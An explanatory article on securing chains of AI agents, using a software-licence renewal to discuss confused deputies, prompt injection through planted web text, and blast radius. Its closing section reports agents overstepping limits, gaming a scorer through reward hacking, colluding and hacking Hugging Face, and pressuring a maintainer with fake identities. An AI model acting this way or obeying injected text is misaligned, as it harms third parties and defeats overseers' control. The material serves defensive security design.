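# Securing chains of AI agent actions across tools, handoffs and organisations

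## What a chain of agent actions is, and why checking each call is not enough

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies now give agents tasks that used to pass through several employees, such as buying software, and one request can set off dozens of actions by several agents on systems with different owners. A chain is the whole sequence of plans, actions and transfers of work that follows from one request. It may branch when two agents work on parts of the task at the same time. Securing a chain is harder than securing a single model because a chain can end in harm even when each model answer and each action looked acceptable at the time.

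### The parts of a chain

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that make software outside the model read, write, send, pay or run something. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a cycle in which each call specifies an operation and its parameters, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model chooses its next step. The order of the calls is not set beforehand, because it depends on what the model reads along the way, including documents and web pages that outsiders wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts both a simple lookup and a bank transfer as tool calls, since both need permission even if their consequences differ.

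A longer task usually has a planner, which many developers call the orchestrator. This agent splits the work and decides which agent or tool acts next. A sub-agent receives part of the task from another agent and may have sub-agents of its own. A handoff passes a task, with its context and authority, from one agent to another. A domain is a set of systems under one owner's identities, rules and logs, and a handoff can stay within one domain or cross into another company's. A principal is a person, organisation or agent whose authority someone can state, limit and record. The scope of a grant of authority is the actions, resources, amounts and time it covers.

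The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard that connects AI applications to outside systems such as databases and search engines. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, an application connects to one or more servers and fetches a list of their tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. When the model chooses a tool, the application intercepts the call, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model. The main MCP software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so each request now travels on its own and any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs information from earlier requests has to get it some other way.

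The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate; a task has an identifier and a state; a message carries text, files or data; and an artifact is the task's output. The delegating agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

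Neither protocol establishes who authorised what. An article published by O'Reilly describes how a system can know which agent is calling and what that agent may access, but still be unable to tell whether an action far down the chain followed legitimately from the original instruction. The article's author has a stake in this problem because he or she is developing a protocol to solve it, but *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also treats as open the question of which properties, including authority, budget and constraints, must survive when one agent delegates a goal to another.

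### The licence renewal

A manager files a purchase request to renew a software licence for no more than $5,000, a limit the supplier must not learn, and hands the job to a planner agent. The planner reads the request and sends a research agent to the supplier's web pages for current products and prices, and a records agent to the internal contracts to find out which edition the company uses and on what terms. It then messages a sales agent run by the supplier and gets a quote of $4,200, which a payment agent pays.

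| Agent | Part in the renewal | What it can reach | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the task, negotiates, decides the next step | Purchase request, sub-agents, sales agent | The company |
| Research agent | Looks up products and prices | Public web pages | The company |
| Records agent | Looks up the existing licence | Internal contracts | The company |
| Payment agent | Pays the supplier | The company's bank account | The company |
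| Sales agent | Quotes a price | The supplier's own systems | The supplier |

The chain can go wrong even if nobody attacks it. Suppose the supplier sells two editions with nearly the same name, and the research agent reports on the one the company does not use. The planner requests a quote for that edition, the sales agent gives an honest price, and the payment agent pays exactly that amount. The company has then renewed the wrong product, even though every agent after the first did its job correctly given the information it had.

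A malicious step can take the same route. An attacker might plant a line on a web page stating that renewal payments now go to a new bank account. If the research agent passes the account number on as a finding, the planner may put it into the payment instructions. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material an agent reads as an instruction. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which hidden text in a single bug report leads a coding assistant to send out cloud credentials and delete the project's history. Afterwards, the log contains only ordinary-looking tool calls.

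An overscoped step may go unnoticed for months. Suppose the company's bank credentials let the payment agent pay anyone any sum. This makes no difference until the planted account number arrives, when the company could lose everything in the account rather than the price of one licence. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its authority if it were compromised or mistaken. Here the blast radius is unrelated to the size of the $5,000 task.

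### The confused deputy

The redirected payment has a precedent from the timesharing computers of the 1970s, on which many customers shared one machine. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold timesharing services. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write any file there. That directory also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

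Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. It wrote statistics under its own permission and debugging output on the customer's behalf, but had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied to a given write. Refusing every file in the system directory would have stopped customers with proper access from putting output there, while refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Engineers added a way for a program to switch explicitly between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The customer supplies a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file cannot have the compiler write output there.

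A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate authority and uses it for someone who lacks it. In the renewal, the payment agent corresponds to the compiler, and its access to the bank account corresponds to the compiler's permission over the system directory. The account number from the web page corresponds to the name of the billing file. It comes from someone with no right to the money, yet it determines how the agent uses the company's authority. The agent's case is worse in one respect, because Tymshare's customer had the right to run the compiler, whereas whoever wrote the web page has no legitimate role in the renewal. Surapani and colleagues accordingly class prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content takes effect with the authority of the human who started the task.

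Hardy's remedy applies fairly well to agents. If the payment agent held only the right to pay the supplier's registered account, up to $5,000, it could not send money to an account number copied from a web page.

### Two permitted calls that leak a secret

Capabilities tie each action to the proper authority, but they do not prevent properly authorised actions from doing damage together. The planner is allowed to read the $5,000 ceiling because it needs the purchase request, and to message the sales agent because it needs a price. Suppose it asks the sales agent whether the renewal could fit within a budget of $5,000. The sales agent, which would have quoted $4,200, now quotes $5,000. The company pays the right supplier for the right product within the approved limit, but it pays $800 more than it would have if the planner had not revealed the budget.

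The read passes its check because the planner has a good reason to open the file. The message passes too, because the planner is allowed to write to this supplier and prices are what they are meant to discuss. The message is harmful only because of where the figure in it came from. Muruaga makes the same point about access tokens, the digital passes that services issue to software. A token can grant the right to read documents and the right to send email without encoding any rule against emailing what was read. Muruaga calls this a confused-deputy problem at the level of composition. That stretches Hardy's term, since the planner properly holds the right to make both calls and Hardy's remedy would not stop the leak.

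Authority moves along a chain as well as information, often without anyone deciding that it should. In one of O'Reilly's examples, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks another agent for a summary, and that agent then works with customer records that no policy had given it access to. The standard answer is attenuation, the rule that authority may narrow but never widen as it passes on. Errors also move along the chain, as the wrong edition did, and they accumulate. If each of twenty steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, errors are independent and nothing later catches them, the whole run has about an 82 per cent chance of being right. Safety is therefore a property of the whole sequence, and a list of approved calls cannot establish it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) also concludes, from research on tool attacks,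 that the full trace of calls, arguments, results and intermediate state needs protecting.

Checking each step on its own can miss many violations. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent built on the model Claude Sonnet, across 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. They tested several monitors on 72 of these runs, 38 of which ended in a violation such as a data leak. A language model that judged each step with no memory of the earlier ones caught 20 of the 38 violations and raised false alarms on 13 of the 34 safe runs. When shown the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violations but raised 16 false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor caught 36 violations and raised 4 false alarms. It keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are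 reversible.

That comparison favours the monitor that keeps a running record, because the rules that decide whether a run counts as a violation use the same three facts that the monitor tracks. The labels are also coarse. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier looks at the tool and cannot tell, for example, whether the agent removed private details from an email before sending it. All 100 runs of the research and communication tasks were labelled violations, which suggests that some harmless emails are among them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often agents leak data, but better evidence that a judge that sees only the current step often cannot reconstruct the history. *Mind the GAP* (2026) lists testing one call at a time as a limitation of its own rules, and cites attack research in which harmless calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90 per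 cent of the time.

### Whether better models or tighter calls would be enough

A reliable enough model might make most of these safeguards unnecessary. A competent human buyer does not reveal the budget or accept new bank details from a web page. If the planner has equally good judgement, a chain-level check will catch little.

The evidence for this view became much stronger during 2026. In July, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports from it that prompt injection attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. It also reports that in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and introduced an automated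 attacker to find weaknesses those tests no longer reveal.

However, in March, before Opus 5 came out, Dziemian (2026) published the results of a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models without the user noticing. Every model was hijacked at least once. Newer models do better, but even a 2 per cent success rate is useful to an attacker who can reuse one planted page against every customer of a supplier. If that rate carried over, the attacker would hijack about one agent for every fifty companies targeted. Willison (2026), writing about an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, accepts that training against injection works but still advises against deployment where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. A payment to a stranger's account is often almost irreversible.

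Supporting the reliable-model view would also take more than evidence that models resist attack. It would take failure rates for whole runs, including honest mistakes and attacks that adapt. By the simple arithmetic above, a twenty-step chain comes out right 99 times in 100 only if each step is right about 99.95 per cent of the time. Good judgement also cannot prevent every failure. However good its model, a payment agent cannot recognise the wrong edition if nobody sent it the contract.

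Strict limits on each call are attractive mainly because they do not depend on the model's judgement. An enforcement point, which is ordinary software outside the model, allows or refuses each action before it runs. If the payment tool accepts only one payee, one product code and a maximum of $5,000, the redirected payment fails whatever the agents have read. Payment for the wrong edition also fails, provided that the product code came from the contract. Surapani and colleagues make the best case for deciding at the tool call, because identity, permission and purpose have to be considered together there, and a check at that point replaces blanket trust in a broad credential issued at the start. But they also name the lack of limits on the combined effect of many calls as one of the main remaining gaps.

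This approach struggles to prevent the ceiling from leaking. A messaging tool that blocked all figures would stop the leak, but it would also stop the negotiation. A filter for the number 5,000 would have to be given the ceiling, and would still let through a hint that the quote is comfortably within budget. Barring any agent that has read the ceiling from writing to suppliers would work, but that rule covers a sequence of actions rather than a single call.

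Part of the disagreement is over words. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a guardrail that judges one step at a time, but it bases each judgement on the proposed action, the user's request and the full history of earlier actions and results, so it judges the chain at every call. The substantive question is how much of that history a check needs to see. Anyone who argues that strict limits work without any history has to show that, for a given set of tools, no sequence of allowed calls ends in an outcome the company forbids. This may well be true for a few narrow tools, but showing it still means working through the sequences once, at design time.

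Those who want to check the chain at run time have to justify the loss of legitimate work. Muruaga tested a system that refuses prohibited combinations of actions, and inserted the attack calls directly so that the result did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with attacks built in, data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent of cases to none. However, the agents' success rate on their legitimate tasks was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 in the other, and the system is guaranteed to block only the combinations that someone thought to list. A company that renews a few dozen licences a year could have to send several renewals back to a human buyer to prevent a leak that costs $800 when it happens.

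## Mapping who holds authority, where content comes from and where it can go

Working through the sequences of actions a chain allows requires a map of what each agent can reach and who can reach it. In the renewal, no single team has all of this knowledge. The finance team issued the bank credential, the purchasing team wrote the planner's instructions, and only the supplier knows what its sales agent does with the messages it receives. Making the map means listing the parts, drawing how authority and content move between them, and looking for routes from an outsider's text to something valuable, or from a secret to an outsider.

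### Listing the parts

The inventory covers every agent, tool, credential, data store, memory and outside party. A memory is anything an agent keeps from one task to the next, such as the planner's notes on last year's negotiation. Surapani and colleagues propose recording who is accountable for each agent, which tools it can call, which data sources can influence it and which sub-agents it can create.

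Configuration files show only part of an agent's authority. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt misses authority that an agent picks up from its surroundings. An agent without permission to delete a backup may still be able to delete it by fetching an administrator's stored token or asking a helper service that has the permission. The coding assistant in Chen and colleagues' scenario could read the cloud credentials because it ran with the developer's privileges.

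In the renewal, the tools are a web browser, a contract search, the purchase-request system, a messaging channel to the sales agent and the bank's payment interface. The outside parties are the supplier, the bank and anyone who can edit a page the research agent might open.

### Drawing the two graphs

Authority and information travel by different routes, so Surapani and colleagues keep them in separate graphs. The delegation graph has an arrow wherever one principal gives authority to another. It orders the principals in five layers:

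1. The human user, who is the source of legitimate authority (the manager).
2. The operator, which configures the agents, issues their credentials and sets policy (the company).
3. The orchestrator (the planner).
4. The sub-agents (research, records and payment).
5. The tool endpoints, which are the systems that carry out the calls (the contract store, the bank's payment interface and so on).

The layers rank authority but do not prescribe a route for delegation, which can branch and merge. In a sound design, each layer has less authority than the one above it.

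The information graph has an arrow wherever content can pass from one place to another. It begins at sources such as instructions, documents, web pages and memories, and ends at sinks, which are the calls that send, pay, write or delete.

A tool endpoint appears in both graphs because it receives authority and also supplies content, and prompt injection depends on this overlap. For example, an agent needs permission to open an email inbox, which puts the inbox at the bottom of the delegation graph. The inbox is also a source in the information graph, because its messages come from whoever chose to write and can influence the agent's next action once it has read them.

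The planner asks the supplier's sales agent for a quote but gives it no authority over anything the company owns. The delegation graph therefore has no arrow between them, while the information graph has an arrow in each direction. A company that drew only the delegation graph would leave out the sales agent, even though it is the party most interested in the company's budget.

Surapani and colleagues give an example in which deciding whether a payment should go through requires both graphs. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, and the agent passes it to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service recognises a valid credential and pays. The delegation graph shows that the user granted only read access, and the information graph shows that the request came from a stranger's email.

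The arrows should include everything the agents can do, even if nobody expects them to do it. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026), a paper on privacy among cooperating agents, uses one graph for the interactions a task calls for and another for who is technically able to communicate. An arrow that appears only in the second graph is a good candidate for removal. For example, if the research agent can message the payment agent directly, the renewal gains nothing from it.

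The next step is to mark the domain borders, which in the renewal lie between the planner and the sales agent, the research agent and the web, and the payment agent and the bank. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that each party sees only its own side of an exchange across a border. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worry that an outside agent may itself be connected to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. It is prudent to draw the supplier as a single box and assume that anything sent into it can travel further.

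The last marks show where an outsider can write text that an agent will read. Web pages and the sales agent's messages are obvious examples. The contract store is easier to overlook because it is internal, but it holds documents that suppliers drafted. If the payment agent reads bank statements, it also reads the reference lines written by anyone who has sent the company money. Outsiders also write the descriptions that come with third-party tools.

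### Two quick tests for dangerous combinations

Once the marks are in place, two rules of thumb help find the agents that need attention first. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls the content can then instruct the agent to fetch the data and send it. Besides messaging tools, data can leave through any tool that makes a web request, an image the agent loads or a link it offers the user to click. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the way out, but no vendor controls the combination a company assembles from several vendors' tools.

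The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An attacker who plants a new account number on a web page needs no private data at all, since the aim is to get the company to pay. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
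- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. Its developers could remove one of the three properties by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment with no real data, or by letting it send only to approved recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If a task needs all three properties in a single session, the agent should not run on its own, and at a minimum a person or some other reliable check has to validate what it does.

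In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the wider test but objected to one of the permitted pairs, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every system that matters to the user, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also relabelled the pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the result then depends on what the person drawing the map counts as sensitive. The research agent uses none of the company's internal systems, yet if it can fill in the supplier's online order form, it can commit the company to a purchase.

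The word "session" causes more trouble in a chain, because each agent runs in its own session with a fresh context. The payment agent passes when judged alone, because it has the bank account and can pay but reads only the planner's instructions, which come from inside the company. Those instructions may contain an account number that the research agent copied from a web page two handoffs earlier and passed on as an ordinary finding. *SafeFlow* (2026), which proposes a defence for groups of agents, distinguishes unsafe routes that are visible in one agent's context from those that appear only when someone joins up the messages, handoffs and tool calls. Applying either test agent by agent catches only the first kind. It is safer to treat the whole chain as a single agent unless something on the route stops the content, and by that standard the renewal has all three properties.

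Neither test is designed to catch mistakes. Meta lists agent errors and excessive privileges among the things its rule does not address, so a chain could pass and still renew the wrong edition. In the case of the leaked ceiling, the planner does meet the trifecta's conditions, because it reads the purchase request, takes in the sales agent's messages and writes back. But the usual remedy of keeping out hostile text would not help, because the planner can reveal the budget without an attacker prompting it.

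Software can do some of this search. In a method called toxic flow analysis, Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of the security company Snyk, labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could carry data out, then looks for sequences of tools that would cause a violation. Because an agent may combine its tools in any way, ten tools give 1,023 possible combinations. A graph makes the problem manageable because the software can look for a route from a bad source to a dangerous sink without listing every combination. Invariant Labs built the method into a scanner that inspects the tools installed on a machine, but its announcement gives no rate of missed flows or false alarms. Such a scan would also not cover other companies' systems.

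### Tracing the routes in the renewal

Content from the supplier's web page can reach the payment tool in three ways:

- Web page → research agent → planner → payment agent → payment tool. The planted account number takes this route.
- Web page → research agent → planner → sales agent → planner → payment agent → payment tool. The wrong edition takes this route.
- Web page → research agent → planner → records agent → planner → payment agent → payment tool. If the planner asks for the contract that covers the edition on the web page, the records agent may find an expired one and appear to confirm the mistake.

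All three pass through the payment tool, so a check there can cover them all. A check on the research agent's findings would also cover all three, but would miss an account number that arrived in a message from the sales agent.

Confidential contract terms can reach the supplier in three ways as well:

- Contract → records agent → planner → sales agent. The planner mentions a term while negotiating.
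- Contract → records agent → planner → research agent → supplier's website. The planner includes a term in its instructions, and the research agent types it into the site's search box, where the supplier can find it in the logs.
- Contract → records agent → planner → payment agent → bank → supplier. The term ends up in the payment reference. By then the price is settled, but the information could help the supplier next year.

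The $5,000 ceiling can leak by the same routes. A filter on messages to the sales agent, where most people would put one, leaves the search box and the payment reference unfiltered. All three routes start at the planner and share no other part, so it is worth asking how much the planner needs to know.

### Estimating blast radius from credentials

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and authorisation among agents, cites work that treats blast radius as the set of all resources a subject can reach in a graph of permissions. To estimate it, an analyst starts with the credentials an agent holds, adds everything those credentials can read, change or spend, then adds any further credentials or services the agent can obtain that way, and repeats until nothing new turns up. Jarmak's stopping point is any place where a further action needs a new authorisation decision. A warning in the prompt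 does not count, because it leaves the agent's access unchanged.

Suppose the company's account holds $400,000, the records agent can read the whole contract folder, and the payment agent carries out whatever the planner orders.

| Agent | What it holds | Most it could disclose | Most it could change or spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Purchase requests, the channel to the sales agent, command of the sub-agents | All purchase requests and all contracts | $400,000, through the payment agent |
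| Research agent | Open web access | Whatever the planner has told it | Orders and enquiries made through web forms |
| Records agent | Read access to the contract folder | All contracts, but only to the planner | Nothing |
| Payment agent | Unlimited bank credential | Payment history, through payment references | $400,000 |

The planner has the largest blast radius in the chain, even though it has no bank credential. A list of who holds which password would have made it look fairly harmless. The table omits the sales agent because the company does not know what credentials that agent holds. The company can only treat everything it tells the sales agent as disclosed.

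The table's low figure for the research agent holds only if the other agents do not act on what it reports, and they do act on the planted account number. The estimate from credentials is therefore a minimum, and the routes in the information graph show how much further the damage could spread. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on cloud security investigations, notes that underestimates do more harm than overestimates because they push the most important asset down the list of priorities. It adds that trust between accounts is often the hardest part to find, since it crosses the boundary of the account under inspection. If the mapmaker is unsure whether an arrow exists, drawing it is safer than leaving it out.

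An agent that runs under its creator's account can have a far larger blast radius than you would expect from its task. A healthcare professional quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* describes a colleague with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it with someone without that access. The second person can then get the records by asking the agent. If the finance director had set up the payment agent under a personal login, the table would have to include payroll. Attenuation prevents this, and Muruaga proves that under that rule a sub-agent's blast radius cannot exceed that of the agent above it.

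### Choosing what to change

Using fewer agents makes the map smaller. If the planner searched the contracts itself, there would be one fewer handoff where the name of the edition could get lost. Merging the planner with the payment agent would not increase the damage the planner could do, because the payment agent already pays whatever it is told to. Merging the research agent with any of the others would be worse, because it would put raw web text in the same context as the ceiling, the contracts or the bank credential.

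Separate credentials reduce the damage without removing any of the routes content can take. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes giving each agent an identity distinct from its user's and its parent's, and giving a sub-agent only the tools, data and contacts its task needs. The records agent could then open only this supplier's contracts. The planted account number could still reach the payment agent, but a narrower bank credential could prevent payment to that account. Credentials can also be too narrow. Jarmak reports that at one organisation, agents with too little access made decisions from partial information, and recommends setting read and write access separately. That is sensible for the contract folder, provided that whoever sets read access accounts for the agent's ability to disclose anything it can read.

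Removing a tool or a piece of data is the most dependable choice, because the route disappears. The payment tool could enforce the $5,000 limit without the planner ever receiving the figure, so the planner could not reveal it while negotiating. This would make the negotiation clumsier. The planner might accept a quote of $5,600, find that the payment fails and have to go back to the supplier, which then knows that the limit is below $5,600.

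The company could also leave the task, or its riskiest step, to a person. For a few dozen renewals a year, that may cost less than securing the chain. But people can also fall for false bank details, and Meta mentions users who blindly click through a warning. A person who approves payments therefore needs something to check the account number against.

A reasonable design for this company keeps the research agent separate, limits the records agent to one supplier's contracts, withholds the ceiling from the planner and has a person approve any payee the company has not paid before. With several thousand renewals a year, those approvals would take a lot of staff time, and the company would have to rely more on limits on what the bank credential can do.

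### How a bad map shows itself

Shared service accounts are the easiest fault to find. To check for them, someone picks a payment from last month's bank records and tries to trace it back to the manager who requested it. If the records name only a general finance account that three agents and an old script all use, the trace stops there, and the bank cannot distinguish between agents that the map shows as separate. This is probably common. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Shared accounts can also link systems that look separate on paper. In an incident Jarmak recounts, a single credential gave access to both a live database and its backups, and the agent deleted both.

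Undeclared shared storage is harder to notice because people don't usually think of a temporary folder as a means of communication. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents had a scratch store that nobody had told them was shared. Within 20 steps, they found and used one another's results. They may not have meant to send messages, since in one version agents built on GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 runs when other agents could read it and in all 50 when none could.

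Deliberate messaging appears to depend more on the circumstances. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents without a messaging tool exchanged messages and code through ordinary files when the experimenters had left an opening request in the folder, but none tried when the folder was empty. The model also mattered. Agents built on Luna wrote no messages in 30 runs, although 149 of the 150 came across the request.

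Whether a route is intentional makes little difference to the map. If the research agent saves a copy of the supplier's page in a folder where the payment agent looks for invoices, the account number can reach the payment agent without going through the planner. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* recommends treating every shared cache, scratch directory or memory service as a communication channel. Agents that don't need to share should have separate storage, and where they do share, the system should log who wrote what.

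A map goes out of date when no one is responsible for the tools on it. An agent approved to search contracts may later gain an email tool, or the operator of a tool server may change what one of its tools does. Either change requires new arrows on the map, even if the company has released no new code. Surapani and colleagues would require fresh approval whenever a tool is added or altered. They also warn about shadow agents, which employees run on borrowed logins or shared keys without registering them. Strict paperwork tends to produce more of these, so registering an agent has to be easier than hiding it.

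A missing arrow on the map is a claim that someone can test. Jarmak suggests attempting the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary identity, confirming that the system that enforces the limit refuses it, and repeating the attempt after every change to a role, tool or delegation. If the map shows that the records agent cannot write to the contract folder, one attempted write will show whether that is true.

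## Catching mistakes and overreach before they pass down the chain

An honest mistake can spread by any route that a planted account number can. Agents also take shortcuts that nobody authorised and pass on the results as ordinary work. Catching either problem usually takes the least work at the handoff, before another agent builds on the result.

### How errors accumulate

If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, then all n steps in a run are right with probability pⁿ. Twenty steps that are each 99 per cent reliable give the earlier figure of 82 per cent. A hundred steps at 99.5 per cent give about 61 per cent, so halving the error rate does not make up for a chain five times as long.

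Real errors tend to cluster in difficult runs, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose one renewal in ten involves a confusing contract on which each step fails 10 per cent of the time, while the other nine never fail. The average error rate is still 1 per cent per step, but about 91 per cent of twenty-step runs finish without errors. A check that catches and repairs 80 per cent of independent errors would also raise the original 82 per cent success rate to 96 per cent.

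The formula overestimates the share of correct runs when steps are less reliable in the chain than they were in testing. A developer may have measured 99 per cent reliability on short tasks with clean inputs, but an agent late in a real run works from a long context and other agents' summaries. If reliability falls to 97 per cent for the last ten of twenty steps, only about 67 per cent of runs are correct.

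Shared causes of error also weaken the checks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus as a remedy for unreliable steps. If three agents are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, a majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if all three misread the same contract clause for the same reason, the vote is no better than a single agent.

### How groups of agents fail

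Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a taxonomy of failures from records of seven agent frameworks at work. It covers 1,642 records, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and has 14 failure modes in three categories:

- **System design:** for example, an agent ignores its task or role, repeats steps or loses track of earlier context.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent fails to ask for clarification, withholds information or acts against its own stated reasoning.
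- **Task verification:** an agent stops too early, fails to check the result or approves a wrong one.

Among individual failure modes, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts repeated steps at 15.7 per cent, actions that contradict the agent's reasoning at 13.2 and disregard of the task specification at 11.8. The three verification modes total 23.5 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as an estimate of how often current chains fail. Cemri and colleagues did not expect better models to remove every failure, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable.

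Many of these failures are hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, found that wrong runs often finish without any error message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

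*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer taxonomy, built from 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. In 94.9 per cent of these runs, the group failed to recover from an error, for instance by ignoring a correction. In 83.4 per cent, the way the group reached agreement was flawed, such as settling on an answer too early. However, 91.2 per cent of a sample of 500 successful runs also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures, but a wrong framing that persisted through the discussion appeared in 8 per cent of successes and 60 per cent of failures.

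The wrong edition in the licence renewal is this kind of persistent error, because every later agent accepts the research agent's idea of which product the company uses. Pitre and colleagues' results suggest that the company would gain more from letting an agent read the contract than from asking more agents for their opinion. Access to retrieved evidence cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The models were open-weight, some of them very small, and they debated test questions rather than handing over work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a purchasing chain.

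### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can pursue the right goal in ways that nobody allowed. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), describes an everyday case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Checking only whether the user had a booking would have missed both actions.

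More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests in which the models ran without some of their usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

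Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the count is a poor guide to how often agents overreach. AISI attributes the overreach to agents having open internet access for downloading tools but no instruction to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's limits. These causes do not explain everything, because some agents overreached even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

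Anthropic reported four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. It was harder to stop, backing off in reruns only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

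In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity problems began to cooperate without permission. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and at several other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers by cheating, and the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach.

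By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of processor time on the investigation. Experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). The company also paused some of its training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended means), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of one another's goals. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed came from those 198.

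In one exchange, an agent paused because it judged that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents that read the messages refused to take part, so the outcome was not inevitable. People also missed a chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after an alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

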